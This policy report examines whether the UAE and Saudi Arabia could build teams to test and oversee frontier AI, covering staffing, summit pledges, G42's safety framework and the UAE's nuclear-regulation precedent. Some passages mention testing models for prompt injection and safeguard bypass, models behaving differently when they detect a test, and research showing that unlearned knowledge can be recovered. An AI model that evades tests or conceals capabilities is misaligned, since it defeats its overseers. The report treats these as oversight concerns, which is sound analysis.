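Governments also buy expertise from these companies. In February 2026 Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2026) agreed to develop AI for its own procurement and personnel systems with Inception, a G42 company. Officials may learn a lot from the project, but the engineers who know those systems best will probably be at Inception, where the state cannot easily ask them to investigate their employer.

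In Saudi Arabia, at least one senior expert has moved from SDAIA to HUMAIN. The engineers who run SDAIA's national databases could learn more quickly than most civil servants to read telemetry, but they would need different training to judge a test of an AI model's biological weapons capabilities.

The universities are a better source of evaluators because much of their research is already public. Abu Dhabi's MBZUAI has students from 49 countries and more than 700 alumni, according to Digital Watch's *UAE university bets on AI to secure global talent*. A testing body of 30 would equal about 4% of those alumni. Some MBZUAI researchers have already tested whether the university's own K2 models would carry out malicious tasks. But MBZUAI also builds models with G42, so its staff would need to stay out of inspections of their own projects.

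New York University's Abu Dhabi campus could provide technical staff with fewer ties to local developers. One of its engineering professors, Tuka Alhanai, joined the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI in February 2026 (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *UN General Assembly Appoints Dr. Tuka Alhanai to Independent International Scientific Panel*, 2026).

King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), a graduate university, could play a similar role in Saudi Arabia. In 2021 it hired Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, to lead its AI initiative. Its biologists and machine-learning researchers share a campus, which would make it easier to assemble a team for biological tests. KAUST's professors depend on state funding, but their careers also depend on their reputations abroad, which approving a weak test could damage.

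### The UAE's testing lab

The UAE already has a body that tests AI models for the government, the National AI Test and Validation Lab. The Cyber Security Council, the federal body for cybersecurity policy, announced the lab on 4 May 2026 with the American company Cisco and two local firms, Open Innovation AI and Emircom. Digital Watch's *UAE launches national AI security lab for certification and cyber resilience* places the lab in Abu Dhabi.

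The most detailed account is a press release by one of the partners, Open Innovation AI (2026), which says the lab is already operating. The lab tests whether attackers can break a model's safeguards or hide instructions in the material it processes, whether the model leaks data, and what risks arise when an agent uses tools. It also checks that nobody has tampered with a model's weights. Systems that pass receive a national certification mark.

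The lab is open to ministries, banks, hospitals, operators of critical infrastructure, and Emirati developers that want to show their products meet national requirements before selling them. The release does not mention any duty to submit a model. It also does not cover models still in training, or models that a tenant such as OpenAI trains in Abu Dhabi and sells elsewhere.

The lab aims to analyse tens of thousands of agents a year. At 50,000 a year, it would have to finish one about every ten minutes, day and night, so most of the work will need to be automated. Automation is sensible for thousands of similar customer-service agents with known weaknesses, but it is a poor way to examine one frontier model, given that British experts spent six hours on a single set of safeguards.

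The release mentions general tests of "robustness and safety" but does not mention testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. The release also gives no staff numbers, so it is unclear whether the lab has skilled evaluators or a few operators running the partners' software.

The partners also have commercial interests in the industry. Cisco supplies Stargate UAE, and Open Innovation AI sells software for managing AI chips. Al Bayan reported that the council and Open Innovation AI jointly launched a cybersecurity model in September 2026. If the lab tested that model, both organisations would be judging their own product. The council also works on software security with Microsoft and G42's subsidiary Core42, according to Al Bayan's *مجلس الأمن السيبراني و"Core42" و"مايكروسوفت" تعزز أمن البرمجيات* (2026).

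Ten months before the lab opened, *A Strategic AI Safety Imperative* (2025), published by Dubai's school of government (MBRSG), called for a more ambitious body, a UAE AI safety institute that would carry out advanced security research, develop ways to verify what developers do, and coordinate with other countries. The lab provides the certification a government needs when it buys AI. It could grow into the proposed institute if the council hired its own researchers and the government gave them access to models in training.

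Saudi Arabia's nearest equivalent is the sandbox proposed in SDAIA's draft Responsible AI Policy.

### Dependence on foreign staff

A technical team in either country would probably rely heavily on foreigners. They make up 89% of the UAE's population, according to Ray and colleagues, who see this dependence as a long-term risk if foreigners leave or other countries compete harder for them. An index they cite ranks the UAE 22nd of 24 countries for the concentration of AI talent.

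Other measures are more favourable because they count arrivals. Boston Consulting Group's talent tracker, which Alexander cites, recorded 208,000 international moves, of which 6% (about 12,500) were to the UAE and about 3% to Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia had more than three arrivals for every departure. Either country could presumably attract a few dozen evaluators if it offered interesting work and real access to models.

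Those figures run to the end of 2025, before the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. They provide a baseline for measuring departures but do not show whether foreign staff have stayed since then. In July 2026, Wamda (2026) still listed experienced engineers and AI architects among the hardest people to hire in the region. It linked the shortage to growing demand, although people leaving because of the war would also make these roles harder to fill.

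Nationality could also limit what foreign inspectors can do. G42 already bars Chinese nationals from working at its data centres, and a large share of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. Halls that hold military data will probably be closed to most other foreigners too. A government might need its own citizens to enter the buildings and foreign experts to test the models from elsewhere.

A foreign employee also takes a personal risk by reporting a problem. Suppose an engineer at a state-owned developer finds that a new model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent, and the managers want to release it anyway. If the engineer's residence depends on the job, the engineer will understand, even without a threat, that dismissal could mean having to leave the country with a family within months.

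Both countries have loosened the link between jobs and residence for some skilled workers. The UAE's Golden Visas and Saudi Arabia's permanent residency let people stay without an employer's sponsorship, and the UAE's Green Visa lets skilled workers sponsor themselves. These permits would help an engineer stay after losing a job, but they would not prevent prosecution under Emirati criminal law, which punishes people who disclose, without permission, secrets they learned through their work.

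Whistleblower laws might not help either. Saudi Arabia passed a law in 2024 to protect people who report crimes, and ADGM protects those who report financial crime or breaches of its own rules. But a developer with a dangerous test result may not have broken any law. A reporting duty like California's would inform the regulator and also make hiding certain incidents a violation that an employee could report, though whistleblower laws would need to cover that violation.

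### What local researchers have found

Researchers in both countries have published work that an inspector could use. In 2024 Ashraf, Wang and colleagues at MBZUAI released *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation*, a set of 5,799 questions for testing whether models refuse harmful requests in Arabic. The questions include direct attacks, disguised attacks, and harmless requests containing sensitive words, which test whether models refuse too much. Five leading models differed widely in how safely they answered.

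The researchers judged the answers to controversial questions from two viewpoints, a government's and its opposition's. Scoring both shows disagreement that a single safety score would hide. The study measures what a model will say, but not how capable it is of causing physical harm.

*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, a 2024 study co-written by researchers at KAUST, is more relevant to dangerous capabilities. Developers sometimes train a model further to make it "forget" harmful information. To find out what happened to that information, the researchers replaced parts of the altered model's internal activity and weights with those of the original. They found that the training mostly changed how the model retrieved the information and did not erase it.

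An inspector should therefore not accept a model's failure to answer as proof that the developer has removed the knowledge. Someone who obtains the weights might be able to recover it with a little more training, so the inspector should also test whether such training recovers it. The study used models much smaller than today's frontier systems, and newer methods may erase information more thoroughly.

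### Borrowing, hiring and joint testing

Seconding researchers from the universities and TII would be the quickest way to build a team. The British institute benefits from a similar arrangement, in which people from AI companies work temporarily in government. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. A Gulf testing body would need a comparable rule for people who hold shares in developers.

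The UAE has tried contracting, since its lab relies on tools from Cisco and Open Innovation AI. Contractors can start quickly and run large numbers of routine tests. But a government that cannot check a contractor's work would have to trust the contractor instead of the developer. Even a small permanent team could repeat a sample of the tests and choose the contractors.

ADIA Lab, a research institute supported by Abu Dhabi's largest sovereign fund, is developing a sandbox with the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology to test how groups of AI agents behave together, according to Middle East AI News' *ADIA-LIST alliance tackles multi-agent AI risks*. Most tests examine one agent at a time and could miss problems that appear only when agents interact. The project could be useful to the UAE's federal government, which plans to run hundreds of agents, but it is a research partnership,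 not a joint inspection of a developer's model.

A partnership with a government institute would bring more relevant experience. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute announced closer work with Germany and Australia and published parts of the software behind its evaluations. A Gulf team could practise with the free software on K2 or Falcon before asking a foreign developer for access to an unreleased model. In return, it could offer Arabic-speaking testers and questions like MBZUAI's, which would help the institute find safeguards that work in English but fail in Arabic.

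## Participation in international AI safety bodies and summits

A foreign testing institute would find it easier to work with a Gulf team if the UAE and Saudi Arabia already took part in joint work on AI safety. Both governments have sent delegations to all four global AI summits since 2023, and the UAE will host one in 2028. Almost everything they signed there is a statement of shared aims. The most specific promises came from two Abu Dhabi organisations, G42 and TII, which agreed in 2024 to publish plans for handling severe risks. G42 published its plan in February 2025, but TII had not published one as of December 2025.

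### What the governments signed

| Date | Document | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, by national leaders | Not a signatory | Not a signatory |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Statement of Intent on AI safety science | Not a signatory | Not a signatory |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Signed | Signed |
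| 11 February 2025 | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Not listed |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |

At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the EU agreed that governments urgently needed to understand AI's risks and manage them together, according to the UK government. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit confirmed governments and organisations* lists both Gulf governments and TII among the attendees.

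The Seoul summit had different participants on each of its two days. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU issued a declaration, which the Australian government reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the same group promised to cooperate on testing. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia belonged to this smaller group, so their absence does not show that they refused to sign.

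The UAE and Saudi Arabia both signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) on the second day of the AI Seoul Summit. It is the most demanding text either government has signed at a summit. According to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*, the signatories committed to identifying the level of risk at which a model would be unacceptable without safeguards, and to developing compatible safety tests. The Paris statement nine months later contained no such thresholds.

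Saudi Arabia is not on the French presidency's list of signatories to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). It did take part in the summit, and the Saudi Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that SDAIA's president attended the opening. French officials told reporters that more countries might sign later, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). A later version of the list adds Cambodia but not Saudi Arabia. Britain, which has the AI Security Institute, did not sign either, so whether a country signed is a poor guide to its ability to oversee AI.

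The New Delhi Declaration has the most endorsers and probably the least content on safety. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the text. Its passage on security recognises industry-led measures and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks, but it does not mention frontier models, risk thresholds or incident reports. Iran endorsed the declaration alongside the UAE, the United States and Israel, days before the war began.

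The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Aletihad's *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026), a state news agency report, describes the UAE as co-chair, but *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications, does not mention a co-chair. The Swiss president expressed interest in collaborating with the UAE when he announced it as the 2028 host, according to Dubai Eye 103.8's *UAE to host AI Impact Summit in 2028* (2026).

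### The Seoul commitments by companies

Sixteen AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists G42 and TII among the original signatories. G42 has also confirmed that it signed.

Each company promised that, before the Paris summit, it would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. Each would set thresholds for unacceptable risk, assess its models during training and before release, and explain how outsiders, including governments, were involved. The companies also pledged "not to develop or deploy a model at all" if they could not manage severe risks, according to DailyAI's *Tech companies across the globe commit to fresh set of voluntary rules* (2024). The commitments did not create an inspector or a penalty for missing the deadline.

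### What G42 promised

G42 published its framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit opened. Two outside groups, SaferAI and METR, helped draft it. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes the main clauses in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

G42's framework has two danger thresholds. A model would cross the biological threshold if it could help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon, or help design a new, much more damaging one. It would cross the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks capable of critical damage. G42's press release also mentioned autonomous decision-making, but G42's summary lists autonomy and manipulation only as possible later additions. A model that deceived its developers would not cross either threshold unless it also had dangerous biological or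 hacking abilities.

G42 tests its models in two stages. It first runs public and in-house benchmarks, and presumes a model is safe if it scores below another organisation's model that evaluators have found to be clearly safe. If these tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability, G42 studies the model in depth, using further training, better prompts and software tools to draw out everything it can do. G42 may also test Arabic or Hindi models in those languages.

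The presumption saves effort on weak models and is reasonable for a company well behind the frontier. But it depends on the benchmarks measuring the right ability. A model could score poorly on general biology questions and still be unusually good at one step in making a pathogen. The presumption also becomes less useful as G42 catches up, because the best models may no longer be clearly below the threshold. METR notes that OpenAI described one of its 2025 systems as close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

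G42 then matches the result to four levels of safeguards for released products and four levels of security for model weights. It must restrict the model's release if it cannot provide the necessary safeguards, and pause further development if it cannot provide the necessary security.

If tests during training showed that a model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, G42 could continue training as long as it could protect the weights well enough. It could do so even if it had not yet found a way to stop users from misusing the finished model. G42's commitment is therefore narrower than the Seoul pledge, which covers development whenever a company cannot manage a severe risk.

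### Who checks G42

A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees the framework. G42 (2025) named four members, all G42 employees: Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer; the head of technology risk; the head of responsible AI; and the general counsel. Jackson was also chief executive of Inception, the G42 company that built the group's safety tests and sells AI products. He would therefore have to weigh a bad test result against Inception's business.

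G42 also promised annual external reviews and a transparency report. The first of each was due by about February 2026 under its own timetable. It is unclear whether G42 completed the review or published the report, and the announcement did not name a reviewer or promise to publish the reviewer's findings. G42 did launch a public leaderboard that uses its own tests to compare models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

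G42 and MBZUAI released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, in September 2025, seven months after the framework came out. The release offers a partial check on how G42 applied the framework. In its technical report, the model averaged 0.75 out of 1 across four groups of safety tests, and its lowest score was 0.56, for cybersecurity and data protection.

Those tests mostly measured whether the model refused harmful requests or resisted manipulation. The framework's thresholds concern what a model can do once someone gets past its refusals, and the developers do not appear to have published findings on either threshold. They may not have needed an in-depth study, because they built K2 Think on an older open model from Alibaba, so the presumption of safety probably applied. It is also unclear whether G42 treats a joint model as its own. A one-page statement with the release, naming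 the comparison model and the benchmark scores, would have settled both questions.

### TII and the companies using Gulf data centres

TII had published no framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It has released several Falcon models since signing, including Falcon-H1R in January 2026, which came with safety test results but no thresholds for stopping. When TII signed the commitments, its largest model was already far behind the leaders, so it presumably thought then that they were relevant, although it could argue that its small models are not frontier AI.

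No Saudi company was among the 20 signatories on METR's list. HUMAIN did not exist when the others signed, but it could adopt the same commitments now. MiniMax, the Chinese lab that built HUMAIN's newest model, had signed but had not published a framework.

METR's comparison also shows which tenants and partners of G42 and HUMAIN had set public limits for themselves as of December 2025. Some companies may have revised their policies since.

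| Company | Connection to the Gulf | Danger thresholds | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Leads the Abu Dhabi campus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Tenant of Stargate UAE | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Runs systems in G42's data centres | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Planned Saudi data centre with HUMAIN | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere | At least 50 megawatts reserved at HUMAIN | No | No | No |
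| TII | Maker of Falcon | No framework | No framework | No framework |
| MiniMax | Built HUMAIN's newest model | No framework | No framework | No framework |

G42 was one of six companies whose policies contained all nine elements that METR looked for, a good result for a company outside the United States. However, METR assessed what the policies covered, not whether the companies followed them, and it had helped write G42's policy.

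Saudi Arabia's position looks weaker. If a Cohere model showed a dangerous ability while training at a HUMAIN site, Saudi officials could not cite any public commitment by Cohere to stop. HUMAIN could fix this by writing halting conditions into its leases.

### The network of safety institutes

The network of national AI safety institutes comes closer to offering practical training. Ten members launched it in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its member list in early 2026 included neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia, and neither is known to have joined since.

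Members develop tests together and run them on the same models to see whether they get the same results. In one exercise, they tested two open models in ten languages, including Farsi, Swahili and Telugu but not Arabic, and had people check the translations and the automated scoring. A later exercise tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

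A new Gulf team would learn things from this work that it could not learn at a summit, such as why two laboratories can give the same model different scores. One may have allowed the model more attempts, or an automated judge may have misread an answer. An inspector who has seen this happen will know what to ask when a developer reports a reassuring score. But the network does not give its members legal access to unreleased models.

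Most founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had signed the Seoul statement on safety science, but Kenya had not, so the Gulf states' absence from the Seoul meeting need not exclude them. They also would not have to build a new institute first, since France's member coordinates several existing public bodies and the EU is represented by the office that enforces its AI Act.

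The UAE's most likely candidate for membership is the National AI Test and Validation Lab, and Saudi Arabia could nominate SDAIA. Both would probably need to hire specialists in dangerous capabilities before they could contribute much. Existing members might worry about sharing sensitive biological tests with either body, so joint work on Arabic-language safeguards would be an easier place to start.

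### Other international forums

Saudi Arabia joined the Global Partnership on AI in February 2026. Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Concludes Landmark Participation in India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) calls it the first Arab member of the 46-country group, which implies that the UAE was not then a member. SDAIA attended the partnership's plenary meeting in Paris in November 2025, according to Ajel's *Saudi Arabia Affirms Commitment to Ethical and Responsible AI Development*. The partnership works through the OECD, and its members support the OECD's AI principles, which are not legally binding. Membership gives Saudi officials access to other countries' research and policy experience, but it does not require members to test models or open their data centres to one another.

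Both countries also nominated experts to the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence led by Yoshua Bengio. For the January 2025 edition, Saudi Arabia's nominee came from SDAIA and the UAE's from the prime minister's office. Panel members comment on drafts written by independent researchers, so the nominees should know the evidence on dangerous capabilities well. This could help their governments if the nominees share that knowledge with the people drafting rules.

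Riyadh's new AI ethics research centre operates under UNESCO's name, but such centres are legally separate from UNESCO, and the host country normally pays for them. Research on ethics can improve how ministries use AI, but the centre has no known role in testing frontier models or supervising HUMAIN. Riyadh also hosted a forum in September 2026.

At the United Nations, "capacity-building" usually means helping poorer countries obtain skills, data and computing power. The General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on this in July 2024 without a vote. The UAE has adopted similar aims in its summit diplomacy. This could make AI's benefits more widely available, but it would not train inspectors for data centres in Abu Dhabi.

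The UAE joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership, in January 2026. Its members mainly want to secure supplies of minerals, chips and energy, but they also want to protect sensitive technology from rivals. A joint statement in June 2026 reportedly committed signatories to pro-innovation regulation. That phrase is vague enough to allow a short law on reporting large training runs. Requiring official approval before a model is released would be harder to defend under it, particularly if an American developer objected.

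### What each forum obliges

The table sorts the commitments by what a participant has to do. None of them carries a legal penalty.

| Forum | Gulf participants | Disclosure | Testing | Attendance or cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations | Both governments | None | General promise to develop compatible tests, at Seoul | Yes |
| Seoul company commitments | G42 and TII | Publish a safety framework | Assess severe risks | Share information with others |
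| Safety-institute network | Neither | Share methods and findings | Joint exercises | Yes |
| Global Partnership on AI | Saudi Arabia | None known on individual models | None | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report | Nominees from both | None | None | Comment on drafts |
| UNESCO centre | Saudi Arabia | None known on individual models | None | Research and events |
| Pax Silica | UAE | None known on individual models | None | Cooperation on supply chains |

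The UAE and Saudi Arabia are most active where participation requires the least of them. This may reflect invitations as much as preference. They did not attend the meeting where the leaders' statement was signed, so they could not sign it, and it is not known whether either has asked to join the network of AI safety institutes. Many other governments have also signed many statements but have no staff to test AI systems.

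### Capacity or reputation

G42's framework is the best evidence that summits can change behaviour in the Gulf. No Emirati law required it, but with a public deadline and expert help, the company produced a document with specific thresholds and a rule for pausing. A future regulator could make the framework compulsory and focus on checking the tests, which would be quicker than writing standards from scratch.

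TII is the best evidence against relying on this route. It made the same promise and missed the same deadline, and neither the summit organisers nor Abu Dhabi, which owns TII, imposed any visible consequence. The government cannot blame the missed deadline on a foreign company or a gap in the law, because the board of ATRC, TII's parent body, could order TII to publish a framework.

Reputation is clearly part of the appeal of hosting. Aletihad says the 2028 summit reinforces the UAE's position as a global technology hub and reflects growing international trust in its approach. But a government that wants to be seen as responsible also gives others some leverage. Foreign delegations could ask the host why a state laboratory has not kept its Seoul promise, or why no Emirati team takes part in joint testing.

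The record of past summit hosts is somewhat encouraging, since all four announced or opened AI safety institutes. Britain announced its institute at the Bletchley summit, and South Korea opened one six months after the Seoul summit. France announced its institute days before the Paris summit, and India announced one about a year before the New Delhi summit. These bodies vary greatly in staff and influence, and some governments might have created them without hosting a summit.

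The UAE has more time to prepare than most of them did. It could have TII publish a framework within months, since G42's offers a local example and TII's researchers know how to run safety benchmarks. Recruiting a team that could contribute to joint tests would take longer, so the government would need to start recruiting well before delegates arrive in 2028.

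## Whether absolute monarchies can and would oversee frontier AI

The UAE's President could set up an AI inspectorate by decree-law, open every data centre in the country to it and have it working long before the 2028 summit. The Saudi king could do the same by royal decree. Neither ruler would have to win an election or persuade a court. But either could just as easily tell the inspectorate in private to leave one company alone, and a foreign government reading its reports would want to know that this had not happened. A Gulf monarchy could therefore oversee frontier AI well and still fail to convince foreign governments that it was.

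### Why an absolute ruler's promise is hard to believe

Economists call this the credible-commitment problem. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, explain it through the debts of English kings. In 1604–05 the Crown borrowed £111,891, nominally for one year, and still owed £20,363 of that in December 1609. The Stuart kings could rewrite the terms whenever they ran short of money, and obtained most of their loans by threat. After the revolution of 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change its agreements, and Parliament represented people with wealth to protect. Government borrowing then rose more than tenfold in nine years.

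A ruler can make promises believable by building a record of keeping them, or by accepting rules that prevent the ruler from breaking them. North and Weingast had very rarely seen a good record be enough. A good reputation brings benefits only in the future, and a ruler whose survival is threatened, usually by war, cares less about the future.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that halting a dangerous training run would cost a ruler's companies $500 million, while a reputation for honest oversight would bring in $100 million of extra business every year from next year. A patient ruler, who values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, would value the reputation at $900 million today and order the halt. A ruler who fears losing the throne might use 70% instead. That ruler would value the same reputation at about $233 million and let the run continue.

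A promise to oversee AI is also harder to check than a promise to repay royal debt. A lender knows the day a payment is late, but outsiders may never learn that an inspector skipped a data hall. If they had only a one-in-five chance of finding out, even the patient ruler would expect to lose just $180 million by cheating. Publishing inspection results would raise that chance, so secrecy makes a promise less credible even when the ruler means to keep it.

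The economist Gregory Clark challenged the historical argument in 1996. He found that returns on English land and private capital barely changed around 1688, so private investors may not have feared the king as much as the theory implies. His finding is weaker evidence against the theory's claim about the Crown's own debts, which are a closer parallel to a ruler's promise about AI.

### How autocrats have tied their own hands

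Autocrats sometimes accept limits on their power. Carles Boix and Milan Svolik argued in 2013 that dictators keep their promises to powerful allies when regular councils let the allies see what the dictator is doing and the allies could remove a dictator who cheated. Saudi princes once had the power to remove a king, and they used it to depose King Saud in 1964. That power looks much weaker today. In November 2017 the Saudi authorities detained princes, ministers and businessmen in a Riyadh hotel, in what the government called a campaign against corruption. The government later said it had recovered more than SAR 400 billion (about $107 billion) in settlements, but most of the detainees never had a public trial.

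The UAE has kept more of this kind of check, since Dubai can block a federal law. However, power-sharing protects the rulers who take part in it, so Dubai's ruler might object if Abu Dhabi took Dubai's revenue but would have less reason to object if Abu Dhabi ignored a dangerous AI model.

Autocrats can also create a court and let it rule against them. *The Struggle for Constitutional Power* (2007), by the political scientist Tamir Moustafa, describes how Egypt's government founded a Supreme Constitutional Court in 1979, partly to reassure investors who feared nationalisation. The court protected property, but it also struck down election laws, and the government had to dissolve parliament. The court restrained the government for about two decades, but it could not stop President Hosni Mubarak from appointing a new chief justice from outside the court and adding judges in the early 2000s.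 Two decades of restraint would still be useful for overseeing AI, which changes every few months.

Gulf rulers have mostly relied on foreign law and institutions for enforcement. The free zones' common-law courts and the London arbitration clause in Microsoft's contract with G42 reassure foreign companies that their money is safe. The UAE's nuclear programme is the best example of this approach for a dangerous technology.

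### What the UAE promised on nuclear power

In 2009 the UAE gave up uranium enrichment and reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used fuel), the two technologies that can turn a nuclear power programme into a weapons programme. Article 7 of its cooperation agreement with the United States bans both on Emirati territory (U.S. House of Representatives, *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States*, 2009). The two governments had signed an earlier version that January, then reopened it mainly to add the explicit ban. No other US partner had accepted such an obligation in this type of agreement before.

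The agreement lets outsiders check the UAE's compliance. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, monitor all nuclear activities in the country. The UAE also had to bring the Additional Protocol, which gives the agency wider access, into force before the United States would license any exports. If the IAEA stopped applying its safeguards, the United States could review designs, demand records, send its own inspectors and install measuring devices.

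If the UAE materially violated the ban, the United States could end cooperation and demand the return of its equipment and material, but the United States would pay the market price for them. The agreement entered into force on 17 December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*. It runs for 30 years, and the ban continues after that for as long as usable material or equipment supplied under the agreement remains in the country.

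The agreement constrains the President in North and Weingast's sense. He could repeal an Emirati law, but he could not amend the agreement without US consent, and breaking it would put the country's reactors at risk.

### The nuclear regulator and the Barakah delay

The UAE repeated the enrichment ban in its own law, *Federal Decretal Law No. (6) of 2009*, which applies to public bodies and private companies throughout the country, including the free zones. The law created the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) and gave it financial and administrative independence and the power to inspect sites at any time. Board members and their families could have no ties to any part of the nuclear business, according to The National's *New law sets UAE's nuclear age in motion*. Abu Dhabi's AI council could not meet an equivalent rule for AI, because its chairman controls G42.

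Foreigners at first ran FANR, the UAE's nuclear regulator. Its first director general, William Travers, had been executive director of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Zawya (2009) reported. Christer Viktorsson, a Swedish-Finnish expert, took over in 2015, when Emiratis made up about 57% of the 186 staff. He told The National that the country could not rely completely on expatriates like him. By March 2026 FANR had 245 staff, 79% of them Emirati, according to Aletihad (2026). The number of Emiratis had grown from about 106 to about 194. An AI regulator could also start under foreign leadership and hire more Emiratis over time.

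Outside experts also reviewed the programme. In 2011 an IAEA team that included 13 senior regulators from 12 countries compared the UAE's rules with international safety standards (IAEA, 2011). Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, led an advisory board (Emirates 24/7, *Blix to head nuclear board*, 2010). The board reviewed the programme twice a year and reported directly to the country's leaders, according to *International Advisory Board*, a page by ENEC, the state company that owns the plant. The rulers could therefore learn about problems from people other than their own managers.

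FANR faced its hardest test at Barakah, the country's first nuclear plant. The first reactor was due to start in 2017 but had no operating licence. FANR deferred operation until 2019 over concerns about the plant staff's expertise, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Builders finished the reactor in March 2018. A year later, Viktorsson said the regulator was "not yet ready to issue the operating licence", according to World Nuclear News' *FANR in final stages of Barakah licensing process*.

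FANR granted the licence in February 2020, after the finished 1,400-megawatt reactor had stood idle for 23 months. By then FANR had reviewed a 14,000-page application, carried out more than 185 inspections and made about 2,000 requests for further information, according to World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives operating licence*.

FANR was not the only source of this caution. The operating company, Nawah, said it needed time to prepare its staff and obtain approvals, according to World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 start-up schedule revised for operator training*. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body, also judged the reactor ready before FANR licensed it (World Nuclear News' *Barakah unit ready for operation, WANO finds*). There is no public sign that FANR ever refused a licence to an operator that insisted it was ready.

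Even so, the head of an Emirati regulator said openly that a flagship state project would have to wait, and nobody appears to have overruled him. This is the strongest evidence that Abu Dhabi's rulers can tolerate a regulator that delays a project they want.

### What frontier AI lacks

| Condition | Nuclear power in the UAE | Frontier AI in both countries |
|---|---|---|
| Promise that binds the state | 2009 agreement with the United States and safeguards agreement with the IAEA | None known on the safety of models |
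| Outside inspectors | IAEA, with the United States as a fallback | American officials can check chips, but no outside body has a right to test models |
| Something to measure | Uranium and plutonium | Chips and electricity, but not copies of a model |
| Penalty | Loss of American cooperation, equipment and material | Loss of chips for breaking export rules |
| Shared safety standards | IAEA standards and decades of operating experience | Company frameworks and voluntary summit texts |

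The lack of a measurable material is the hardest problem to fix. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If someone removes that much from a store, inspectors can look for the missing plutonium. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte each, take up one terabyte and fit on a drive the size of a matchbox. A thief can copy them without changing the original.

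A future AI agreement could verify limits on training more easily than limits on where a finished model goes, because chips are easier to count than copies of a model.

The rulers' incentives also differ between nuclear power and AI. A serious accident at the Barakah nuclear plant would harm the UAE first, because its cities depend on desalinated seawater from the Gulf. A model trained near Abu Dhabi could do most of its damage in another country.

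The UAE could apply a few of the nuclear safeguards to AI without a treaty. It could hire an experienced foreign evaluator to lead an AI regulator, bar board members and their families from investing in AI companies, and invite an expert panel to report to the President twice a year. If it published the panel's reports, these steps would give outsiders some reason to believe them.

### A weaker bargain for Saudi Arabia

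Commitments that depend on a foreign supplier can weaken when the supplier changes its terms. In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia announced their own civil nuclear agreement. It does not require the kingdom to adopt the Additional Protocol, and it includes a path to enriching uranium up to 20%, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). The association opposes the deal, arguing that it will increase the risk of a Saudi weapons programme. The Trump administration says a separate safeguards arrangement with Riyadh is an adequate substitute for the protocol.

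Saudi uranium enrichment would first depend on a two-year joint study of whether it made commercial sense, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf. The safeguards arrangement would cover only installations under the agreement, so other Saudi nuclear sites could fall outside it. As of 3 December 2026, AGSI expected the deal to come into force later that month.

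The Saudi deal could also loosen the Emirati one, including the UAE's model promise not to enrich uranium. In 2009 the United States promised the UAE terms no less favourable than those it gave any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If Saudi Arabia gets better terms, the UAE can ask for consultations on amending its agreement, but it would not automatically gain the right to enrich.

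The chip rules have moved in the same direction, since G42 no longer needs a licence for each purchase. An AI commitment that relied on the United States alone would last only as long as an American administration cared about it.

### Two years on the money-laundering grey list

The UAE has also changed its behaviour under international pressure without a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and sends assessors to check whether countries comply. Its 2020 evaluation of the UAE found serious weaknesses, including few prosecutions for money laundering in Dubai. In March 2022 the FATF put the country on its "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring.

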